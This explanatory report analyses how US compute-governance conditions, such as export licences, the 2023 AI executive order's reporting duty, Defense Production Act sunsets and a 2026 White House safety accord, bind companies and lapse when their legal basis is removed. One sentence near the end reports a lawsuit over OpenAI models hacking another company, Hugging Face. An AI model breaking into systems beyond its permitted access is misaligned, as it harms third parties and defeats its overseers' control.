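# Why conditions on AI computing power lapse when their legal basis is removed

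## What is a compute governance condition, and what is its legal hook?

Compute governance is the use of computing power as a point of control over artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A government can pass a law requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft or identify their customers. Often, governments have instead tied such duties to something a company wanted, such as a licence to export chips, a government contract or the end of a lawsuit. A duty imposed this way is a condition, and it binds a party because that party sought or accepted a permission, a payment, a contract or a settlement. The legal act or event that makes the condition binding is its legal hook. If the hook is removed, the condition lapses unless somebody provided for that in advance.

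Most experience with such conditions comes from the United States. The leading designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) are US companies, and the country has no general statute on advanced AI, so successive administrations have relied instead on export law, procurement and presidential orders.

### Why chips make a convenient point of control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people: outsiders can detect it, owners can deny others access to it, anyone can measure it, and few firms supply it. Large clusters are detectable because of their size. They estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A cluster that size needs an industrial building, permits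 and a power allocation. Owners can deny access because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the wafers that do the computing and joins them to the memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and all three have effectively sold out. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC relies on. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government with leverage over these ten companies, plus Nvidia and AMD, has leverage over most of the world's supply.

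Controls on chips may not work by themselves. Officials can find a data centre by satellite, but they cannot see what the machines inside are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls rely on somebody being able to check, after the sale, who uses the chips and for what, and to catch chips that reach a forbidden buyer through a third country. The controls provide no means of doing either. This is one reason governments want conditions such as a duty to report or to admit inspectors, which give officials information that a prohibition alone does not.

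Critics also object that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which makes controlling chips less effective over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that whoever has the most compute will very likely stay ahead and can use that lead to develop countermeasures. This reply is reasonable for the most advanced models, but it is weaker for a rule with a fixed compute threshold, because developers can stay below the threshold while their models keep improving.

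### How a condition differs from standing law

Standing law is a statute or regulation that binds everyone in a class, whether or not they ask the government for anything. A condition binds only those who ask for something or agree to be bound. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Ruhl and Biber, 2014) describes the usual way the two are combined, which legal scholars call the permit power. A legislature prohibits an activity through standing law and lets an agency allow it on conditions the agency chooses.

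The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on chips, used to print on its licences a term that forbade re-export without prior US permission. According to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*, BIS dropped the term from general use in December 2014 because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its standing rules on what needs a licence, already contained the same prohibition. The change did not allow exporters to do anything new. So the test for whether a duty depends on a licence is whether it would still bind a company that had never applied for one. If it would, losing the licence changes little.

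Conditions can also attach to exemptions. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule exempts shipments to qualifying buyers with US headquarters from the licence requirement, provided that the exporter reports them.

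### The chain from authority to enforcer

Every condition depends on five linked elements: a source of authority, an instrument, a trigger, a duty and an enforcer. A chip export licence illustrates all five.

The authority comes from Congress through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Under the act, the president may regulate exports and must do so primarily through Commerce. Commerce uses this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes under the act, and through the individual licences that BIS issues under the EAR.

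The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the US measure of chip power. This equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

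The duty is whatever the licence and the regulations require at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Issuance of licenses*, a section of the EAR, limits a licence to the goods, use and parties named in the application, and requires the applicant to tell those parties which conditions apply to them. The Bureau enforces these rules and can fine a company and deny it export privileges. It can also make payment of a fine a condition of keeping a licence, for at most two years.

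The instrument can take several forms, which lawyers sometimes call vehicles:

- A statute is an act of the legislature. It lasts until the legislature repeals it or until its own expiry date, called a sunset.
- A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. Removing it normally takes another rule.
- An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal effect only if it draws on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains, and a later president can revoke it.
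- A licence lets a named party do something that the law otherwise forbids, on stated terms. BIS can also approve a foreign buyer in advance as a "validated end user", who then needs no licence for each shipment.
- A contract makes the duty part of a bargain, and the government enforces it as a customer would, by withholding payment or ending the deal.
- A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. A company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt, and changing it takes the court's approval.
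- A pledge is a public promise with no legal penalty behind it.

### One operator, five hooks

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 20,000 H100s. That is about 1/750 of the world total, which was 15 million H100 equivalents according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026), but it is far above the thresholds in American rules. The data centre's machines hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The government wants the operator to guard those weights, screen its customers, and report every quarter on who rents large amounts of computing.

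| Vehicle | Trigger | Guarding weights | Screening customers | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | An agency, on the president's order, sends demands to owners of large clusters | The agency sets a security standard, if some statute lets it | The agency requires identity checks, if some statute lets it | The agency demands the data under a statute that allows it to collect information |
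| Export licence | A supplier applies to ship the chips to a site abroad | A licence term names a standard for the site | A licence term rules out certain customers | A licence term requires reports to BIS |
| Contract | The operator agrees to host a federal agency's models | A clause protects the agency's models, and perhaps no others | A clause covers customers who share the agency's machines | The report is part of the work, and a missing one can hold up payment |
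| Consent decree | The operator settles a government lawsuit | The decree orders a security programme | The decree orders checks that address the conduct in the lawsuit | The operator reports to the government or a court-appointed monitor |
| Statute | The operator's cluster passes a size set in the act | Every operator of that size must meet the standard | Every operator of that size must screen | Every operator of that size must report |

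The three duties could be worded identically in every row, but the number of companies they cover and what it takes to end them would still vary.

### Five ways the chain breaks

Revocation removes a condition's legal basis, and how hard that is depends on whether the basis is an executive order or a statute. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders immediately but cannot repeal a statute alone, according to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of work by Congress's research service. The 2023 executive order on AI, which included a duty to report large training runs, was revoked.

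A legal authority can expire without anyone deciding to end it. Congress renews the Defense Production Act only for limited periods. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct industry and demand information from it. If the hypothetical operator owed its quarterly report under that act, a missed renewal would make it unclear whether the report was still required, unless a savings clause (a provision that keeps existing duties alive after the law behind them ends) covered it.

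Non-enforcement leaves a rule's text unchanged but removes its practical effect. In May 2025 Commerce told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports. A year later GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, but that the rights and obligations in it "no longer function in practice". A rule can also go unenforced without any announcement. Bauerle Danzman (2026) writes in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the government has gutted the capacity to enforce a BIS rule against Chinese and Russian technology in American cars, though the rule remains law.

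A condition can also lose its trigger while every legal text stays in force, if the sale falls through or a rule change means the buyer no longer needs permission. Companies can also remove the trigger themselves. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres as one, so Morrison Foerster advised firms with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve customers headquartered in China from the rest. If the invented operator's site were abroad, 12 million TPP would be less than 4% of its capacity, and it could avoid that particular licence requirement by limiting such customers to about 750 chips.

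Release by agreement is the least visible of these endings. The two parties to a contract can change or end it whenever both wish, and the people a security clause protected have no say. A consent decree is harder to change or end this way because the judge must also agree.

### Why governments choose conditions, and what they give up

Compute governance conditions rest on existing laws partly because no statute was written for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. It also found that existing powers could support part of such a system, and named the Defense Production Act and the EAR among the most promising. An administration that cannot get a bill through Congress, or does not want one, can start with those powers.

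Existing powers also let the government act faster than any legislature could. On June 2, 2026, the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government certain advanced models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave the government a preview of its new model. On June 12 Commerce nevertheless used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to Model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it shut off access worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. HSF Kramer also doubts how voluntary the review scheme is, since developers who stay out of it now have sudden export controls to fear.

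The government can also bargain for conditions when it grants export licences. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a model and, as Fortune (2025) reported, asked "why not expand it?" By December the government had approved a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review, which gives officials something to trade in each case. But the government can use that leverage only once per deal. If it grants a licence in return for a share of revenue, or for foreign investment in American data centres, it may not get security measures as well.

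One drawback of negotiating every export is that the rules become less predictable. Bauerle Danzman argues that companies then spend money on lobbying that would have gone into research, and she notes that Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. That increase is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it, since Nvidia could have paid for the lobbying without cutting research. Her point about allies is harder to dispute. Governments that had prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule's published tiers each had to negotiate separately for chips, with little assurance that the terms would last. Customers also face some of the risk. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government after the June controls cut those staff off from Anthropic's models.

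A government that relies on conditions also leaves some operators uncovered. If the invented operator bought its chips at home, sold nothing to the government and had never faced a lawsuit, none of the licence, the contract or the decree would apply to it. An executive order could bind it only as far as an existing statute allowed.

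## What happened to the duty to report large training runs when the 2023 executive order was revoked?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. Section 4.2 required AI developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, and required owners of the largest computing clusters to disclose those clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The reporting duty ended that day, although Congress had not changed the statute that made it possible.

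### Who had to report, and what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set separate reporting duties for developers and cluster owners. A company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing that it intended to, had to report its training activities, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from theft or tampering. The term means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security or public health risk. The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Until the government wrote testing guidance, the results had to include those from any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

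Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

Biden left the exact thresholds to the Commerce Department but set temporary ones. Under these, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

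An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The cluster threshold therefore works out at:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% use, such a cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and it reaches the model threshold in:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

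So a cluster just big enough to report could train a reportable model in a month. The hypothetical operator with 20,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, and would have had to train a single model for about 145 days before that model became reportable. These figures depend on the number format, which the order did not specify. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if 8-bit operations counted, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have been big enough to report.

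### From the statute to the survey

Section 4.2 of the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring the reports within 90 days. Companies did not have to report until Commerce required it.

Commerce's power to collect this information came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), as BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. President Obama delegated that power to Commerce in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and Commerce passed it to BIS. On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as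 developing or planning these models.

Biden had asked for ongoing information, which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned within six months. BIS would reply with questions about security, weights, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If its activities later fell below the thresholds, it would have to keep confirming that for seven more quarters.

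BIS also proposed to change what counted as a cluster. The proposal raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower networks. It removed the reference to a single data centre, which could have brought in clusters spread across several buildings.

The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. The count was low partly because the thresholds were high in 2024, when all or virtually all models in use fell below them. By the start of 2026, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents were enough for 150 clusters of reportable size, so the rule would probably have covered more companies every year unless BIS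 raised the thresholds.

It is less clear that the DPA authorised BIS to collect all the information it wanted. BIS argued that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. This argument works well for computing capacity, which is an ordinary industrial resource, but less well for tests of whether a model can copy itself. BIS defended asking about those tests by saying that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries misusing such models. Trump revoked the order before BIS issued a final rule that anyone could challenge on this point.

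### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Public comments on BIS's proposed rule had closed 101 days earlier, but BIS had not issued a final version. A proposed rule binds nobody, so the new administration had nothing to repeal and could leave the proposal unfinished.

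Finishing the rule sooner would have made some difference. BIS had cited the DPA and Obama's 2012 delegation as authority for the rule, alongside Biden's order, so it could have argued that a final rule still had a legal basis after January 20. To remove the rule, the new administration would normally have had to issue another one and explain why. But it could also have told staff not to enforce the rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule four months later, and a final rule couldn't have guaranteed that anyone at BIS read the reports.

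The power to demand information outlasted the order. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act was still in force on the day of the revocation, and Trump could have sent the same survey to the same companies. But the act leaves the use of this power to the president's "discretion", and Congress had never required presidents to ask AI companies about their training runs. For fifteen months, the duty to report had rested only on Biden's instruction to Commerce, which Trump could cancel on his own.

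Whether any company went on sending BIS the same information is hard to establish from outside. The DPA bars the government from publishing what companies submit under it, unless the president determines that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Some cooperation did continue by other routes. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, test their models, and both kept working with it after the revocation. Those agreements were voluntary and did not depend on section 4.2. They also covered only two of the companies that BIS might have surveyed. (California later put some related duties into state law.)

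Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review scheme for advanced models. The Congressional Research Service lists it as having several tasks similar to those in Biden's order. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline. Biden's order required companies to report training runs even while they were still planning them.

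The public also knows less about the newer scheme. Biden's thresholds and the questions BIS planned to ask appeared in the Federal Register. On September 9, 2026, more than three months after Trump's order, a group of advocates was still asking the White House to publish the framework for its reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### What became of the order's other products

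Much of Order 14110 did not concern the duty to report training runs, and a good deal of that other work survived. By July 2024, federal agencies said they had completed every action due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Trump's revocation could not undo finished studies, such as the Treasury's report on AI and cybersecurity in banks. The government's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI stayed available and lost no legal force, because it had always been voluntary. A pilot scheme that gives academic researchers access to computing power also kept running.

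The new administration replaced some of what the order had produced with its own versions. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued new rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI, replacing those it had written under Biden. In June, Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and competitiveness. Biden had also directed agencies that fund life-science research to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025, Trump ordered the screening framework to be revised or replaced.

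The clearest loss besides the reporting duty was an AI safety board of outside experts that advised the Department of Homeland Security. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

Biden's plan for cloud companies is harder to classify. Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. The plan had a stronger legal basis than the reporting duty, because it rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and built on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021. Revoking Order 14110 left that earlier order in place, but the rule was still unfinished.

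Presidents keep some of the orders they inherit. Order 14148 cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. But the reporting duty had relied on Obama's 2012 delegation, which Trump left in place during his first term, and the cloud plan relied on an emergency that Obama declared in 2015. Any president may want to use the powers these older orders provide. Order 14110, by contrast, was Biden's main policy on a contested subject, and Trump had campaigned on cancelling it. These cases are too few to show how often presidents revoke orders in general, but they suggest that a duty is safer in an order that the other party also finds useful.

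### Conditions on federal land

Six days before leaving office, Biden tried to make safety duties a condition of leasing federal sites, which AI developers wanted. Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites they could lease to companies building AI data centres. To get a lease, a company would have to meet security requirements for the site and work with Commerce to evaluate its models for national security risks.

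Trump revoked this order as well, on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318. He kept the idea of building data centres on federal land but dropped the duty to have models evaluated. The Energy Department announced its four chosen sites the next day, so developers had not yet signed leases on Biden's terms. If they had, the duties would have been part of a contract, and revoking the order would not by itself have cancelled them.

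### The White House accord of September 2026

The next attempt to set safety duties for the leading developers had no basis in statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. As Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the document is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred term for AI, but its text refers to the agreement as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

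The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Reports differ on whether Musk signed for xAI (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) or SpaceX (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026; The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

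According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. All of this information stays with the company and its auditor, whereas Section 4.2 had required companies to report it to the government.

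The accord's wording commits the companies to very little. They "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly to set standards. Martin, who used to help negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the government committee that reviews foreign investment, writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. By law, the agreements he worked on had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. He finds that the accord leaves others to create those conditions.

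Trump called the accord "morally binding". He argued for self-regulation on the grounds that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, which asks every company to bring in an outside auditor. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a better reason for caution about legislation, saying that technical progress had made Congress's earlier AI proposals obsolete. Companies can revise their own standards much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though he thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI open.

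Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies that signed the accord for "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg also described it as a start. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Martin's main worry is that safety work takes staff and computing power away from making models more capable, which is what customers pay for, and that the accord does not change this trade-off. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.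 Liability does not require Congress to act first, and OpenAI already faces a class action in California over an incident in which its models hacked another company, Hugging Face.

On December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January 2027. The deadlines answer part of Martin's criticism, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on a given day. They do not specify how much the auditor can see, and a company that misses them faces no penalty.

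## What happens to duties when the statute beneath them expires?

Even if Trump had left the 2023 order alone, the duty to report training runs would have faced a different legal problem eight months later. On September 30, 2025, most of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the statute Commerce had used to demand the reports, expired. Congress revived it 43 days later.

Repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature, while a statute with a sunset date expires if Congress does nothing. A repeal can also remove a single provision, whereas a sunset usually ends a whole group of powers at once, including ones nobody objected to. But Congress often revives expired statutes, and orders that relied on them can then take effect again. If Biden's order had still been in place when Congress revived the DPA, Commerce could have resumed its demands without a new instruction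 from the president.

### A statute that lives by renewal

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 for the Korean War and gave it an expiry date. Congress has since renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2018 renewal was one of the longer ones and lasted until September 2025.

The extensions since then have been short. Congress ended the 2025 lapse on November 12 through *Public Law 119-37* (2025), a funding act that extended the DPA to January 30, 2026. The annual defence policy act then extended it to September 30, 2026. The third extension, one line in another funding bill, moved the date to December 11, 2026. That line appeared in August in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the bill became law on September 2, as GovCon Wire's *New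 CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

In early December 2026, the DPA is still in force but due to expire within days. Cohen (2026) reports in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators on the next funding package ended the weekend of December 5 and 6 without a deal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would fund the government until March 19, 2027. Funding the government does not renew the DPA, because the act has its own expiry date, which Congress has to change separately.

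The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the act for longer, until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version, and bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in January. The bill would also restrict the act's power to put government orders first, so that presidents could use it only in a declared emergency or disaster. The act's sunset gives its critics some leverage, because they can withhold renewal until they get changes. If the act were permanent, they would need a majority of their own to amend it.

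The political risk to an AI duty under the DPA would have come mostly from disputes over the act's other uses. Presidents have used it for missiles, vaccines, baby formula and minerals, and some members of Congress objected when Biden used it for clean energy. This range of uses makes renewal likely, but it also means that an argument over energy subsidies could have interrupted reports on training runs.

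The 2025 lapse was also not as unusual as it looked. The Congressional Research Service counts "at least two" lapses in 40 years, the other running from October 1990 to August 1991. But the amendment history printed with the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, the DPA's sunset section, shows two more gaps soon afterwards. Congress let the act run out on September 30, 1991, and renewed it on December 6. It let the act run out again on March 1, 1992, and renewed it on October 28. Adding up the three gaps gives:

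301 + 67 + 241 = 609 days

That is about 20 of the 24 months between October 1990 and October 1992. Each time, Congress backdated the renewal to the day the act had ended, so formally there was no gap.

Backdating works well enough for contracts and payments, but less well for a duty with criminal penalties, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was lawful at the time. If a reporting duty really had stopped during a gap, a later act could not have made it a crime to have missed a report then.

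### What survived the 2025 lapse

The DPA's most used power is the priority rating, which an agency can attach to a contract or purchase order. The supplier must then accept the work and do it before any unrated work. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to contractors, cites a GAO count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. That is nearly 1,000 a day, or about 42,000 in a normal 43-day period.

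During the lapse, agencies could not award new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones. Contracts that already had a rating kept it, because the sunset section contains a savings clause. Under subsection (c), termination does not affect the carrying out of "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" before the end date.

The clause is less clear about framework contracts, under which an agency signs once and then orders as needed. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under a framework that already carried a rating, since each order was part of carrying out the original contract. If so, a good share of those 42,000 orders could have gone ahead, and the lapse mainly hurt agencies starting new contracts.

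Four sections of the act never expire. One prevents presidents from using the DPA to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. Another protects companies from liability for complying with a DPA rule or order, even if a court later finds it invalid. This matters to a supplier that delays a commercial customer's order to fill a rated one. A third allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them some protection from antitrust law.

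The fourth is the government's power to review foreign takeovers. Connor Martin, the critic of the White House accord, used to negotiate security agreements with companies under this power. Those agreements are conditions, like a reporting duty attached to a licence, and they rest on the same statute as the 2023 survey. The review power expired with the rest of the act in October 1990, but Congress exempted it from the act's expiry date in August 1991, and it has not needed renewal since.

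### Would the reporting duty have survived?

If Biden's order had stayed in force and BIS had been collecting quarterly reports when the DPA lapsed, companies' duty to keep sending them would have depended on whether the savings clause covered that duty and whether the power behind it had expired at all.

A company would probably have won on the savings clause. The clause covers only an obligation that somebody "entered into", and nobody enters into a government survey. Courts also tend to read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which here are "contract, guarantee, commitment". A demand for information has very little in common with these, or with the loans and payments that the rest of the subsection deals with. In the government's favor, "obligation" can mean any legal duty, and the clause cannot be limited to bargains that both sides made freely, because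 suppliers must accept rated orders.

It is less clear whether the power itself ends with the act. The power comes from section 705, which the U.S. Code reproduces as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Section 705 is not among the four permanent sections, so the sunset section appears to end the power on the same day as the rest of the act. But section 705 appears to continue it past that date, because it lets the president demand information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

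There is a good historical argument that the power ended. In 2003, Congress passed an act that amended section 705 and added the liability shield to the list of permanent sections. Congress could easily have made section 705 permanent in the same act but did not.

The argument for survival seems better, though. If section 705 ended with everything else, the words about two further years would never have any effect. Its absence from the permanent list doesn't settle the matter, because the list also omits the savings clause and section 706, which allows prosecutions to continue after the act's powers end. Both of those provisions apply only after a termination, so Congress must have expected some unlisted text to stay in effect. On this reading, the government kept its power to ask questions for two more years so that it could finish what it had started.

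That would not quite have been enough to preserve the AI reports. Section 705 covers only demands that serve the act's administration. It allows industry studies, and BIS's presentation of its AI survey as one supports keeping the reports. But with most of the act expired, there was little left to administer beyond old contracts, and quarterly questions about training runs that had not yet begun look more like a new programme than part of winding down an old one.

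The outcome would have depended on whether a company wanted to contest the reporting requirement. Section 705 punishes wilful failure to report with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government would have had difficulty proving that a company acted wilfully when its lawyers could point to the sunset section. It could instead have issued a subpoena and asked a court to enforce it, but a contested case could easily have outlasted the 43-day gap, which would have contained at most one quarterly deadline. Most likely, cooperative companies would have reported on time, and an unwilling one could have delayed a single report until Congress renewed the act.

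A company refusing to report would also have risked exposing its own secrets. Section 705 also contains the rule against publishing what companies submit. If the section had expired, that rule might have expired with it, and earlier reports would have had only whatever protection other trade secret laws gave them.

The result would have been clearer for a contract. Suppose the hypothetical operator with 20,000 H100s had signed a DPA agreement on September 29, 2025, to supply computing to the government, with a clause on guarding model weights. That clause would have survived the lapse because it was part of a contract. If BIS had sent the operator a demand for quarterly reports on the same day, its lawyers could have argued two days later that it no longer had to comply.

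Another statute might have filled part of the gap. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* is worded almost identically to section 705 and also gives the president power to demand information, but it has no time limit. It applies only to the administration of certain chapters of military law, so BIS would have had to show that its questions about AI served one of those chapters. BIS had not relied on that power in 2024.

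Trump has treated the DPA as a reserve power over AI. In September 2026, he said the government could already control AI threats with the DPA and existing national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned that these tools had never been tested against the most advanced models. The DPA was then less than three months from its next expiry date.

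### How export controls outlived their statute

Export control duties continued through a much longer lapse. Before 2018, the Export Administration Regulations were based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, another temporary statute. The act was out of force from 1990 to 1993, from 1994 to 2000, and again from August 2001. It was in force for only about two of the 28 years between September 1990 and August 2018.

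Exporters still needed licences whenever the Export Administration Act lapsed, and very little changed in how they applied. Each time, the president declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, citing the lapse itself as part of the emergency. The 1977 act lets presidents regulate dealings with foreigners when they find an unusual threat from abroad. The president then ordered Commerce to keep applying the same regulations, and renewed the emergency every year.

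An executive order could not replace everything in the lapsed act. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), a company challenged a penalty that BIS had imposed for export violations. The 1979 act had let companies take such cases straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the president's order directed that the act's provisions continue as far as the law allowed. The appeals court ruled that it could not hear the case, because only Congress can decide which cases the lower federal courts hear. The right to appeal directly to that court had therefore ended with the act in 2001, even though the penalty system continued.

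Emergency powers could not have kept the AI reporting duty in force in the same way, because the 1977 act covers only property and transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It covers a chip shipment to Singapore or a foreign customer renting an American data centre, which is why Biden's plan for cloud companies could use it. It generally does not cover an American company training a model on its own American machines.

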